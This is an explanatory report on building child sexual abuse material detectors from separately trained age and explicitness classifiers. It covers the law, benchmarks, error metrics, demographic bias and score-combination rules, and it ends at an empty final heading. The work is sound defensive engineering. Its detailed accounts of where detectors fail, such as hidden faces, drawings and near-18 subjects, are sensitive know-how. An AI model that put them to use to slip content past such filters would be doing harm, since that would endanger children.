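# Building safety classifiers by composing concepts instead of collecting forbidden examples

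## Why build a detector from parts

A safety classifier is a program that decides whether a service should block a piece of content, such as an uploaded photograph, or send it to a human reviewer. Developers usually build one by collecting and labelling examples of the content they want to catch, then training a model to distinguish them from everything else. This method doesn't work for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning images and videos that depict the sexual abuse of children, because developers are generally not allowed to possess any examples.

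Even so, the need for detection is large. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for reports of suspected abuse, received 21.3 million reports in 2025, with more than 61.8 million files, according to its *The Work Never Stops* (2026). In the UK, the communications regulator Ofcom recommends in its *Statement* (2026) on additional safety measures that some services use technology capable of detecting previously unidentified CSAM.

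One response is to build the detector out of parts. A developer can lawfully train a model to judge whether a photograph shows someone under 18, and to judge whether a photograph is sexually explicit. A detector that makes both judgements and flags the images that meet both criteria might then catch CSAM without having been trained on it.

### What hash matching finds and misses

Most large services begin with hash matching. Software reduces an image to a short code, its hash, and compares the code with a list that a hotline or police force has computed from confirmed CSAM. The service needs only the list, so it never has to hold a library of the images. An exact hash matches only an identical file, but a perceptual hash can also match an altered copy. According to *CaseLinker* (2026), a paper on comparing investigation reports, Microsoft's PhotoDNA still recognises a known image after resizing,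 cropping or colour adjustment. The lists also grow quickly. The Internet Watch Foundation, the British hotline, added 317,101 new images and videos to its list in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

However, even matching that tolerates cropping can't detect a newly made photograph, because it isn't on any list. At the UK border, officers can check a phone against the national Child Abuse Image Database in about 15 seconds. The UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) acknowledges that the scan will miss abuse images that offenders have made but police have not yet added to the database. Image generators make the problem worse by producing pictures that no list yet contains. The same factsheet reports that the Internet Watch Foundation identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, a rise of 26,385% in a year.

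### Why developers cannot simply train on examples

The forbidden class is the content that a detector must find. The obvious way to catch new images is an example-trained classifier, which learns from labelled examples of that class. The first obstacle to building one is that US federal law bans producing, distributing, receiving and possessing child sexual abuse material, as the US Department of Justice's *Citizen's Guide To U.S. Federal Law On Child Pornography* explains. Justia's *2020 US Code* (2020) reproduces a defence to the possession offence for a person who had fewer than three items and promptly, in good faith, destroyed or reported them. This defence protects someone who comes across an image by accident, but it could not cover a training set.

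England and Wales also criminalise possession. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers create a "technology testing" defence for organisations they authorise. Section 111 concerns tests of whether a technology can create prohibited material or was made to do so, and does not mention holding images to train a detector. No one can rely on the defence yet. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) report in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* that the government is still putting it into operation and that the United States has no equivalent.

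Only a few bodies can therefore lawfully hold CSAM. *Position: Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules from a mainly American standpoint. Hotlines and police can legally hold CSAM and train models on it. AI developers generally can do neither, though they can obtain hashes. Kale and colleagues point out that police have the authority to train detectors but may lack the money or expertise.

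Using these images for research can still cause the harm that the rules exist to prevent. Circulating them victimises the children in them again, and training a model on them can add to the risk, because an attacker can sometimes recover training images from the model. *Minimizing Risk Through Minimizing Model-Data Interaction* (Coelho, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports that the UK government therefore forbids training on its Child Abuse Image Database, even when police handle the data. For *Seeing without Looking* (2022), Laranjeira, Macedo and colleagues analysed a Brazilian police collection without looking at it and published only aggregate statistics. They withheld the detailed numerical features of the images because someone might use them to generate new ones.

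People also have to label the examples, and Kale and colleagues list trauma and post-traumatic stress among the risks of exposure. The labels may also be inconsistent. Laranjeira and colleagues cite a study in which police experts disagreed widely about indecency and age, especially for older adolescents.

Child sexual abuse material is also a small share of what most detectors examine, despite NCMEC's millions of files. *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*, from the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, gives a rough idea of the proportion. The charity checked NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 web images for training nudity detectors, and found nearly 680 that it knew or suspected to be abusive material of minors. That is about one in a thousand, though the charity did not search for abuse images that were new to it. Labelled collections are also small.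 The one that Laranjeira and colleagues studied, one of the few benchmarks in the field, holds a little over 2,000 images, including ordinary ones.

### Three open cells and a closed one

A concept is a property that an image either has or lacks. The two concepts "shows a person under 18" and "is sexually explicit" divide all photographs of people into four cells.

| | Not sexually explicit | Sexually explicit |
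|---|---|---|
| Adults only | Ordinary photographs of adults: open to study | Adult pornography: open to study where lawful |
| A person under 18 | Ordinary photographs of children: open to study, with safeguards | CSAM: the forbidden class |

An image falls in the closed cell only when both concepts are present. Let A be 1 if an image shows a person under 18, and E be 1 if it is explicit. A composed detector estimates A and E separately and flags the image when both equal 1. The age part can be trained on ordinary photographs of children and adults, and the explicitness part on ordinary and pornographic photographs of adults. Each part's training data includes examples with and without its own concept, but none that combine the two. The detector therefore depends on compositional generalization, which is the correct recognition of familiar concepts in a combination absent from training.

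US law offers some support for the scheme, because the federal definition also combines two concepts, sexually explicit conduct and a person under 18. But the two are not independent. The US Department of Justice notes that a picture of a naked child may be illegal if it is sufficiently suggestive, even if it shows no sexual activity. "Explicit" may therefore mean something broader in the bottom row of the table than in the top row, and a part that learned the concept from adult pornography may have learned it too narrowly.

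Every explicit image in the open cells shows an adult, so a single model trained on all these cells can learn to treat explicitness as a sign of adulthood, and would then miss the forbidden class. A detector can also fail at binding, which means assigning each attribute to the right person or object. For example, a screenshot may show a family photograph in one window and an adult advertisement in another. Both concepts are present, but the image does not belong to the forbidden class.

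There is some evidence that models can combine concepts that were kept apart in training. Kale and colleagues trained image generators on separate photographs of blond people and of people wearing glasses. The generators then produced blond people in glasses, although the training data had no examples of the pair. The paper presents this as a danger, since a generator might combine children and adult content in the same way. The result is mildly encouraging for detectors, but generating a combination is a different task from recognising one, and age and explicitness probably interfere with each other more than hair colour and glasses do.

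### Counting hits and errors

Suppose a detector examines 100,000 images, 100 of which belong to the forbidden class. The numbers are invented, but the proportion is close to what the Canadian charity found in NudeNet.

| | Forbidden class | Permitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 999 | 1,079 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 98,901 | 98,921 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of forbidden images that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of permitted images that it wrongly flags, here 999 of 99,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged images that are forbidden, here 80 of 1,079, or about 7%. More than 90% of a detector's flags can therefore be wrong even when its false positive rate is only 1%.

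The cause is the base rate, the share of examined images that are forbidden, which here is 0.1%. If it were 10%, the same detector would flag 8,000 forbidden images and 900 permitted ones, and its precision would be about 90%. Readers therefore need to know the base rate to interpret a precision figure.

Many detectors give each image a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which an image is flagged. AUROC summarises performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that a random forbidden image scores higher than a random permitted one, and guessing gives 0.5. AUROC does not depend on how common forbidden images are, so a detector with a high AUROC can still have poor precision when they are rare.

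### From nudity filters to models that answer questions

Researchers were composing detectors before the approach had that name. Early police tools such as NuDetective detected only nudity. This helped to sort seized files, but a study reviewed by Coelho and colleagues found that skin-based filters easily confused CSAM with legal pornography. Sae-Bae and colleagues added a test for children based on skin texture and the distances between facial landmarks. Neural networks later replaced these hand-made measurements. Macedo and colleagues, for example, combined Yahoo's OpenNSFW, a general pornography detector, with their own model that estimated age from faces. Laranjeira and colleagues observed in 2022 that a decade of work had mostly improved the techniques, while the goal remained to detect children and to detect nudity or pornography.

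Coelho and colleagues gave the name "proxy task" to a substitute task, such as age estimation, on which researchers can train a model without examples of the forbidden class. Their protocol for choosing proxy tasks ends with a test on police data.

Each of these systems needed a labelled collection for every concept. Vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, reduced this need. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, turns images and captions into vectors and places an image's vector close to those of matching captions. A developer can write a concept as a caption and measure how close each image's vector is to the caption's. This is called zero-shot use, because the model has not been trained on labelled examples of the task.

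Newer models can answer questions about an image directly. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Cretu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) compares several generations of child detectors. Its face-based systems report a child when the lowest age estimated for any face is under 18, and another system also uses the body. The researchers also asked LLaVA, a question-answering model, whether the image contained a child, and in one version they defined "child" first. Part of a detector can now be a sentence, which is easy to write and revise but still needs to be measured like any other part.

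### Three meanings of "without forbidden examples"

Developers can attach this phrase to quite different arrangements, and an assessor should find out which one applies.

In the strictest sense, building a detector without forbidden examples means that no forbidden image has entered any stage of training. That is hard to guarantee for a developer who starts from someone else's data or model. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection found forbidden images in the NudeNet collection, and also found more than 250 academic works that cited the collection, used it, or used a classifier trained on it. Of 50 projects that it reviewed, 29 relied on the NudeNet classifier or model. The owner of a contaminated collection may not know that it is contaminated. Google suspended the accounts of an app developer who had uploaded a widely used training set to online storage, unaware that it contained CSAM,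 as 404 Media reported in *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data*. A developer's statement that they never collected forbidden images is therefore a weaker assurance than a check that found none.

A looser arrangement keeps forbidden images out of the parts but uses some to fit the final combining step, for instance to set the weight of each part's score. This may need few examples, because a simple combining rule has few numbers to set. The examples still need a lawful custodian, such as a hotline or police partner, who could do the fitting. Kale and colleagues note that companies may in certain cases extract embeddings, which are numerical summaries of images, from CSAM found on their own platforms and train detection methods on them. The resulting detector may be good, but it was trained partly on the forbidden class, so its results are not evidence about a detector built without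 forbidden examples. Testing on forbidden images is separate from training on them. Coelho and colleagues evaluated a model on real police material, and they describe it as having no weights trained on sensitive data.

The remaining option is to replace real examples with artificial ones, which is a sensible way to supply missing examples for many kinds of harmful content. Generating artificial CSAM, however, is generally itself a crime, because many legal systems prohibit the depiction whether or not a camera recorded it. Kale and colleagues describe AI-generated CSAM as illegal in most countries and say that only law enforcement may generate it. UK law treats a computer-made image that looks like a photograph as a "pseudo-photograph", and the UK government states that making or possessing such an image of abuse is already an offence.

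The law is less clear in the United States, where the Supreme Court held in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) that purely synthetic imagery is protected unless it is obscene or depicts an actual, identifiable child. Mai and colleagues explain that Congress responded with a narrower ban on obscene depictions. This leaves developers little to work with, because training images must resemble photographs to be useful, and the federal definition includes computer-generated images indistinguishable from an actual minor. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) states that even attempting to generate CSAM is unlawful in the United States, whatever the intent and whether or not the attempt succeeds.

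Artificial images from the open cells are still an option. In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) wanted to recognise small add-on files that specialise an image generator for abuse. They built the age part of their harmless stand-in from synthetic pictures, so they didn't need photographs of real people, and they produced no sexual content involving minors. They tested only on harmless stand-ins and warn that success there does not guarantee success on files made for abuse.

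## Choosing the parts and measuring each one

*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* splits the US definition of CSAM into "person under 18 years of age" and "sexually explicit conduct". A composed detector therefore has an age part and a conduct part. The age part is easier to specify because it has a numerical cutoff, while countries and hotlines define explicit conduct differently.

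### What a simple split loses

Nudity and sexual conduct are different things, but a developer who needs a conduct part will usually come across nudity detectors first, because several are free to download. Gutfeter, Gajewska and Pacut (2024), in *Detecting sexually explicit content*, studied images collected by Dyżurnet, the Polish hotline, mainly from public reports. The hotline's experts had sorted the images by content and marked any visible private body parts. About 9% of the images they considered not sexual had such marks, and nudist-beach photographs are a typical case. About 12% of the images in the most explicit category had none. Even a perfect nudity detector would therefore raise false alarms and miss some explicit images.

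The age part has a similar problem. The law usually depends on how old a person is, but an image shows only how old they look. Kireev, Meier and colleagues (2025), in *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild*, told their annotators to judge apparent age and not to look anyone up, partly because many jurisdictions include apparent age in their definition of CSAM. This rule also lets annotators treat photographs and drawings alike. However, a detector that matches these labels perfectly has learned to recognize who looks under 18. It will still be wrong about a 17-year-old who looks 22, and better training on the same labels won't fix that.

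Some images show no face, and some show no real person. Kireev and colleagues counted any depiction of a human under 18 as a child, including paintings, cartoons, statues and partly visible bodies. Some countries' laws cover drawings and others' don't, so a developer has to settle the question before measuring anything. If the concept includes drawings, a flagged cartoon of a child is a hit, and otherwise it is a false alarm. (Turning vague rules into conditions that a program can check is part of the work of combining the parts.)

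### Four ways to estimate age

Most child detectors start with the face and compare the youngest estimated age with 18. If they find no face, they report no child.

The way a model reports age affects how well it can identify children. Amazon Rekognition, a commercial service, returns an age range for each face, so the developer must decide which number in the range to compare with 18. When Kireev and colleagues used the bottom of the range, they found 64.1% of the images with children and wrongly flagged 5.1% of the others. With the midpoint, they found 61.0% and wrongly flagged 2.5%. FairFace, a free model, is even less precise. It assigns each face to an age band, and one band runs from 10 to 19, so it can't distinguish a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old.

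MiVOLO estimates age from the body as well as the face, so it can give an estimate for someone who has turned away from the camera. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* reports that adding the body left recall unchanged at 59.1% on one set of web images. But that set contains only images in which software had already found a face, so there was little chance for body information to improve recall.

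A caption can also indicate that an image contains a child. The simplest approach is to search the caption for words such as "toddler", but matching parts of words causes errors, such as finding "brat" in "celebration". A language model can read the whole caption instead. Neither approach helps when the caption doesn't mention the child. For example, Kireev and colleagues found a child in a photograph whose caption described only a stranded whale. An uploaded photograph may also have no caption.

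The newest approach is to ask a vision-language model whether the image contains a child. *VLAgeBench* (2026), a benchmark of age estimation by such models, describes CLIP and similar models as strong at zero-shot classification but limited at fine-grained estimates such as age. It also warns that prompt wording critically affects performance.

Caetano, dos Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Neglected Risks*, asked several versions of LLaVA whether there were any children in a picture. One version found 87.0% of the images with children and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the others. When the researchers told it to ignore cartoons and children whose faces were not visible, its recall fell to 14.7% and its false positive rate rose to 62.1%. The same instruction raised another version's recall from 98.3% to 99.0%. A developer who changes either the model or the question therefore has to measure the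 part again.

### How many children the detectors find

Kireev and colleagues built their dataset because existing collections contained only faces and had no captions. They started with 2.3 million captioned web images from CC3M, a public collection, and used software to keep those that showed people. They drew 10,000 of these at random, and two of the researchers labelled every one. The two agreed that 1,675 images contained a child and 8,262 did not, and they set aside the 63 they could not agree on.

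The paper reports an agreement score of about 0.98, where 1 is perfect. Having 63 disagreements in 10,000 would produce roughly that score, so it seems to describe agreement after the two annotators had discussed their differences. Two people labeling such images independently would probably agree less often.

The best detector in that study combined Amazon's face-based estimates with a language model that read the captions, and flagged an image if either method found a child. Its recall was 75.3%, with a false positive rate of 8.2%. Amazon's method missed some children whose faces were hidden or only partly visible.

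Six months later, *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* compared more than 20 detection methods on the same images and on 2,000 more from LAION-Face, a collection of web images that contain faces. The table shows the method with the highest recall for each kind of input.

| Images | Method | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | Seconds per image |
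|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | Caption: DeepSeek-V3, a language model | 58.8% | 5.9% | 66.7% | 7.3 |
| CC3M | Image: LLaVA | 87.9% | 10.9% | 62.0% | 0.16 |
| CC3M | Both: LLaVA and a long keyword list | 93.9% | 35.0% | 35.2% | 0.17 |
| LAION-Face | Caption: DeepSeek-V3 | 67.5% | 7.0% | 56.5% | 7.0 |
| LAION-Face | Image: Amazon Rekognition | 86.1% | 7.1% | 62.2% | 0.52 |
| LAION-Face | Both: Amazon and DeepSeek-V3 | 92.4% | 13.3% | 48.5% | 7.5 |

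The best recall, about 94%, is much higher than 75.3%, but the last few points added many false alarms. LLaVA with access to the caption, but without the keyword list, had a recall of 89.8% and a false positive rate of 13.0%. On these 10,000 images, adding the keyword list would have found about 70 more images of children and raised about 1,800 more false alarms. For most purposes, the detector without the keyword list is the better choice, despite its lower recall.

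Amazon's face-based service did far better on LAION-Face than on CC3M, where Kireev and colleagues measured a recall of 61% to 64%. The two collections differ in other ways, but hidden faces and drawings probably explain much of the gap. A builder should expect the CC3M figure if users can upload any kind of image.

The benchmark's definition of a child also affected the results. When the researchers told LLaVA the legal definition, that a child is anyone under 18, real or fictional, its recall on CC3M fell from 87.9% to 84.2% and its false positive rate fell from 10.9% to 7.7%. The model wrongly flagged fewer images without children, but it also missed more images with them.

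Time and money also limit the choice. The combination with the highest recall on LAION-Face would have needed an estimated 11,920 days and $23,400 to label all 34 million images one at a time. The researchers instead used LLaVA and the keyword list, which took nine days on eight high-end graphics processors. That combination found 87.3% of the children in the LAION-Face sample, compared with 92.4% for the more expensive one.

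Caetano and colleagues reported a recall of 99.0%, which seems to beat all of these results. They measured it on 1,364 images they had chosen by hand after searching captions and descriptions for words such as "children", "family" and "school". The false positive rate was 24.4%. When they ran the same model and question on 100,000 images from Open Images, another public collection, recall fell to 71.7% and the false positive rate fell to 16.2%.

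Part of that fall came from wrong labels in the collection. Caetano and colleagues checked the errors and found many adult women whom the annotators had labelled "Girl", as well as children labelled "Man" or "Woman". The model also made errors of its own. It often mistook teenagers for adults, and it reported children in crowds of adults and in a photograph of a woman holding two dolls. The true figure for everyday images is probably between 71.7% and 99.0%, but the study can't narrow that range.

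### Errors near the age of 18

A benchmark that groups all children together can hide a detector's failures on the hardest cases. Young children are easy to recognise, so a detector can find nearly all of them and still miss many 17-year-olds.

*Underage Detection through a Multi-Task and MultiAge Approach for Screening Minors* (Gaul, Fidalgo and colleagues, 2025) presents a face-based detector for this problem. The researchers took an existing model that produces a numerical summary of any face, left it unchanged, and trained a small network with five outputs on top of it. One estimates the person's age in years, and the other four estimate whether the person is under 12, 15, 18 or 21.

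Children were scarce in the training data, so the researchers divided the images into 12 age groups and drew from each group equally often. They also left a gap around each age threshold by excluding people close to it from the training for that threshold. For example, they trained the under-18 output without anyone aged 15 to 20. These people still helped to train the age estimate, which shares most of the network with the threshold outputs. This sharing was necessary, because recall stayed at or below 92% when the researchers removed the age estimate and kept the gap.

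The researchers wanted to miss no more than 1% of minors, because a missed minor could mean an undetected case of abuse, while a reviewer can correct a false alarm. A plain age estimator could reach that target only by flagging everyone who seemed to be under 32, instead of under 18. At that setting, 45% of the people it flagged were minors. The new detector raised this to 56%.

On a harder test set, with unusual poses, strong expressions and poor image quality, the new detector still found about 99% of minors, and its precision was 51%, compared with 38% for the plain estimator. The harder set is the more useful test because the researchers chose the threshold on the easier one, but it isn't fully independent, since some of its images also appear in the easier set.

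Younger children were much easier to separate from everyone else. At 99% recall, precision was 88% for the under-12 output and 56% for the under-18 output. Gaul and colleagues attribute the difference to faces changing more quickly in childhood than later.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) provides a finer breakdown. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) tested commercial and academic age estimators on about 11 million official photographs, and NIST has updated the results as developers submit new software. One test imitates a shop that asks for proof of age from anyone who looks under 25. NIST counts it as a false positive when the software judges a minor to be 25 or over, but the same error is a miss for a composed detector that treats everyone who looks under 25 as a possible child.

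The next table shows how often four of the algorithms made this error on photographs from immigration offices, according to the August 2025 update.

| Algorithm | Age 14 | Age 15 | Age 16 | Age 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| idemia-002 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 1.9% |
| yoti-003 | 1.0% | 1.7% | 3.9% | 6.7% |
| roc-000 | 2.0% | 3.7% | 6.3% | 10.3% |
| hzailu-001 | 24.6% | 33.6% | 44.4% | 52.2% |

Even with a margin of seven years, the best of these algorithms missed about one 17-year-old in 50, and the worst missed more than half. According to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, the newest algorithms in NIST's May 2026 results have smaller average errors and smaller differences between demographic groups.

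NIST's results also complicate the case for a dedicated under-18 output. Hanaoka and colleagues found that software giving only a yes-or-no answer about an age limit did no better than comparing an estimated age with the limit. Gaul and colleagues found that a dedicated output clearly helped. The studies may not conflict, because Gaul and colleagues trained both versions on similar data, while NIST tested finished software without controlling how developers had built it. A builder can try both approaches on the same images with little extra work.

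All of these figures come from pictures with a usable face, and most of NIST's come from posed photographs, so they are closer to a face-based age part's best performance than to its performance on a typical upload.

### Recognising explicit content

A conduct part can examine the whole image or look for particular regions. A whole-image classifier can use the setting and the way people interact, but its decisions are hard to explain. A body-region detector draws a labeled box around each exposed body part, which a reviewer can check easily, but someone still has to decide which boxes amount to explicit conduct.

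Gutfeter and colleagues compared these approaches in 2024 on 7,688 of the Polish hotline's images. They were not allowed to see the illegal images, so they ran their software on an isolated server and received only aggregate results. A whole-image classifier separated explicit images from others with 90.17% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 89.27% when they cut out each person and classified the pieces, perhaps because some useful evidence was outside the cutouts. Their body-region detector was 86.15% accurate on the narrower question of whether private body parts were visible. They concluded that it could not serve as the only classifier, though it could make the system's decisions easier to explain.

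The choice of approach affects accuracy less than the choice of training data. Those classifiers had learned from the hotline's own images, including illegal ones. When the researchers trained a classifier only on adult pornography and ordinary photographs, as the builder of a composed detector would have to, its accuracy on the hotline's images fell to 70.99%. About 64% of those images were explicit, so labeling every image explicit would have been about 64% accurate.

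This result is discouraging, but it comes from a single collection of adult pornography, and many of the images were nearly identical video frames. The collection also defined pornography more broadly than the hotline did, which Gutfeter and colleagues thought was probably part of the cause. Their test images were unusually difficult too, since nearly half of those labelled neutral contained nudity or mild erotica. A modern classifier with more varied training data might do better, but a builder can't assume it will.

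More recent comparisons use legal images. *KidsNanny* (Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues, 2026) tested several public detectors on 1,054 images from the sexual category of UnsafeBench, a collection for testing image classifiers. People had labelled 683 of the images unsafe and 371 safe. The researchers were promoting their own commercial detector, so the table leaves it out. The false positive rates in the table were calculated from the published precision and recall.

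| Detector | Type | Recall | Precision | False positive rate | Milliseconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FalconsAI | Whole image | 40.7% | 91.2% | 7% | 7 |
| AdamCodd's classifier | Whole image | 67.8% | 81.2% | 29% | 7 |
| Freepik | Whole image | 76.1% | 86.8% | 21% | 16 |
| NudeNet | Body regions | 78.2% | 74.0% | 51% | 35 |
| LlavaGuard | Vision-language model | 83.0% | 86.2% | 25% | 4,138 |

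NudeNet's precision of 74% looks respectable, but the detector flagged half of the safe images. Its precision is high only because about two-thirds of the test images were unsafe. LlavaGuard had the best recall, but it took more than 250 times as long per image as Freepik, which had a slightly lower false positive rate. (Panchal and colleagues also tested Google's ShieldGemma 2, but their figures for it are inconsistent. They imply more misses on a subset of the images than on the whole set.)

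The choice of safe images matters just as much. The same study ran the detectors on 11,685 pictures without people, and each correctly passed about 99% of them. By testing on such pictures, a vendor could truthfully advertise a 1% false positive rate for a detector that wrongly flags half of the difficult images. A useful test set for a conduct part needs permitted images that resemble explicit ones, such as swimwear, medical photographs, breastfeeding and art.

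Developers also use the same body-region detector, NudeNet, in different ways. In its evaluation of image generators, *SHIFT* (2026) counts NudeNet's labels for exposed feet, armpits and bellies as nudity. That may suit its purpose, but a conduct part built on those labels would flag ordinary beach photos. *SHIFT* accepts a detection when NudeNet's confidence reaches 0.6. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) sets the threshold at 0.8 because lower settings produce many false positives. Readers can therefore infer little about a detector's errors from its name unless the developer also states the labels and the threshold.

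Raising the threshold doesn't remove every error. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) manually checked 1,800 detections from a body-region detector on images chosen for their clear nudity, and still found both missed and false detections.

Some newer classifiers give degrees of explicitness instead of a yes or no. According to *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), Freepik's model sorts images into neutral, low, medium and high, and learned from 100,000 images that software had labelled. The same paper measures exposed skin as a share of the visible person, but doesn't count the face as exposed skin, so that portraits don't score highly. This is a useful measure of nudity, but it can't show whether an image is sexual. Degrees let a builder set the cutoff to suit the rule, although someone still has to check what falls on each side of it. For example, *MONET*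 (2026), which describes how a large image collection was filtered, reports that one range of scores from a detector called Bumble contained mostly mild or safe images, with nudity typically in sculptures and paintings.

### What to measure for each part

A builder should settle each part's definition and threshold before testing, then report recall and the false positive rate for each group of images. Precision is a poor way to compare groups whose base rates differ.

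For example, Gaul and colleagues' under-18 detector had a precision of 61% for White people and 24% for Black people. This gap may overstate the detector's bias, because many of the Black people in the test data were adult men in police photographs, while many of the White people were children from a university's face database. With so few Black minors to find, precision for Black people would have been low even if the detector had made errors at the same rate for both groups. The difference in recall, 100% against 94%, is stronger evidence of bias, though differences in age and image quality may account for some of it.

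For the age part, the age bands should be narrow near 18. NIST sensibly reports results for each year of age from 14 to 20. The adult bands matter too, because a detector that flags most 19-year-olds may still have a low false positive rate if the test adults are mainly middle-aged.

Error rates can differ greatly by sex. In NIST's test with an age limit of 25, the algorithm yoti-002 wrongly passed 0.9% of boys aged 14 to 17 and 6.3% of girls the same age. Another algorithm, neurotechnology-000, did worse on boys. Gutfeter and colleagues reported that 45% of the people marked in the hotline's images were girls and 3% were boys. An average over equal numbers of boys and girls would therefore understate how often yoti-002 would miss girls, who appear most often in such material.

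Skin tone is harder to measure. Hanaoka and colleagues decided not to infer it from photographs, partly for technical reasons and partly because they expected age estimators to respond to many other facial features. They used region of birth as a rough substitute for ethnicity. The algorithm cvut-001 made the same error on 3% of 17-year-old men born in Eastern Europe and 27% of those born in West Africa. A builder who reports results by skin tone should explain who assigned the labels and how, and should not present region of birth as skin tone.

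The conduct part needs these breakdowns as well. Caetano and colleagues cite a finding by Leu and colleagues that explicit-content classifiers made more errors on images of women, younger people and people with lighter skin. The age bias is a particular problem because a composed detector needs its conduct part to work on young people. Testing on ordinary photographs of children can reveal false alarms, but errors that appear only when both concepts are present need a separate test.

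Image quality affects both kinds of error. The under-18 detector of Gaul and colleagues had 99% recall and 56% precision on their main test set, but 93% and 21% on the least colourful images. In NIST's tests on people aged 18 to 24, yoti-003's average error was 2.4 years on police photographs and 4.3 years on webcam pictures from border crossings. A test set should therefore include the blurred, dark and compressed images that the service will receive.

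The builder should also measure results separately for photographs, drawings, sculptures, computer-generated images, and pictures with text on them. LlavaGuard detected 83.0% of the unsafe images in the full UnsafeBench test but 74.8% of those that contained text.

All of these breakdowns require many images. The LAION-Face sample contained only 237 images of children, so a measured recall of 92.4% is uncertain by about three percentage points either way. To show with 95% confidence that a part misses fewer than 1% of a group, a tester needs about 300 images from that group and no misses. Four age bands, two sexes and three skin-tone groups make 24 combinations, which would need about 7,200 images. Splitting these further by image quality or medium would require even more.

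## Combining the parts into one decision

An age part and a conduct part give two outputs for each image, but a service has to make one decision about whether to flag the image. The rule that combines the outputs affects how many forbidden images the detector misses and how easily an assessor can find out why, even though it may be a single line of code.

### From two scores to one flag

The simplest rule sets a threshold for each part and flags an image when both scores exceed their thresholds. This makes the flag a conjunction, a condition met only when all of two or more concepts are present. The builder can adjust each threshold separately, for example by treating everyone who looks under 25 as a possible child, and can estimate the effect from tests of that part.

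However, this rule ignores how far a score is from its threshold. Suppose each part gives a score from 0 to 1 and both thresholds are 0.5.

| Image | Age score | Explicitness score | Both above 0.5? | Lower score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.98 | 0.48 | No | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Second | 0.55 | 0.55 | Yes | 0.55 | 0.30 |

The rule flags the second image, although both of its scores are close to undecided. It doesn't flag the first, which almost certainly shows a child and may well be explicit. Multiplying the scores would rank the first image higher. Taking the lower score flags the same images as applying the same threshold to each score, but it also produces a single number, so an operator can send the highest-scoring images to reviewers first.

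Another option is to lower the threshold for one concept when the other seems to be present. A detector might normally flag images with an explicitness score of at least 0.5, but use 0.3 when the image seems to show a child. This suits a service that bans all explicit images and wants to be stricter about those showing children, but not one that allows adult pornography, because the detector would still flag explicit images that show only adults.

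With a vision-language model, the builder can instead ask a list of yes-or-no questions and flag the image only if every answer is yes. One question can refer back to another, which helps with binding. In the earlier screenshot with a family photograph and an adult advertisement, two scores for the whole image would both be high, but a question about the conduct of the person who looks under 18 could correctly get the answer no.

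### When multiplying works

Let A mean that an image x shows a person under 18, and E that it is explicit. The probability that both are true is

P(A and E | x) = P(A | x) × P(E | A, x)

The last term is the probability that the image is explicit, given that it shows someone under 18. Simply multiplying two scores replaces this term with P(E | x), the probability that the image is explicit whoever it shows. These probabilities are equal only if learning the person's age would not change the probability that this particular image is explicit.

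The scores also have to be calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 70% of the images a part scores at 0.7 should have the concept. Many detectors' scores aren't calibrated, and the similarity between a CLIP image vector and a caption isn't a probability at all.

These conditions matter mainly for doubtful images. When an image is clear, each probability is close to 0 or 1, and so is the product. But if both probabilities are 0.6, the product is 0.36, while the probability that both concepts are present could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6. The lower of the two probabilities is always the top of that range, so a builder who uses it instead of the product chooses to flag more images.

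A plain product may not suit CSAM, because in US law "explicit" can cover more when the person is a child. P(E | A, x) is then higher than P(E | x), so the product is too low.

A conduct part trained on pictures of adults estimates the probability that an image is explicit given that it shows an adult, but the formula requires the probability given that it shows a child. The builder can't hold the explicit examples a model would need to learn that probability. Lowering the conduct threshold for images that seem to show a child helps, but the builder has to guess how far to lower it.

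### How misses add up

Suppose the age part finds 94 of 100 forbidden images, missing six, and the conduct part finds 95, missing five. If they never miss the same image, a detector that needs both parts to respond misses 11 and has a recall of 0.89. If the conduct part's five misses are all among the age part's six, the detector misses only six and has a recall of 0.94.

Joint recall can't be lower than the sum of the two recalls minus 1, which is 0.89 here, or higher than the smaller of the two, 0.94. If the parts miss images independently, joint recall is the product of their recalls, 0.94 × 0.95 = 0.893. This is close to the worst case because the two parts would rarely miss the same image. Joint recall is higher if both parts tend to fail on the same images, such as dark photographs, because each shared failure counts as only one missed image.

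The range of possible joint recall widens as the parts get worse. LLaVA found 84.2% of the images with children when its instructions gave the legal definition, and Freepik's classifier found 76.1% of the unsafe images in its test. If a detector combined these two parts and each kept its recall on the forbidden class, their joint recall would be between 60% and 76%, or 64% if their misses were independent.

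Adding more conditions lowers recall further. Five conditions with 95% recall each have a joint recall of about 77% if their misses are independent. Splitting a rule into more questions is therefore worthwhile only if it makes each question easier to answer.

This arithmetic assumes the builder knows each part's recall on forbidden images. But the available figures come from ordinary photographs of children and explicit images of adults, and a part may do worse when both concepts are present.

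### The Stable Diffusion filter

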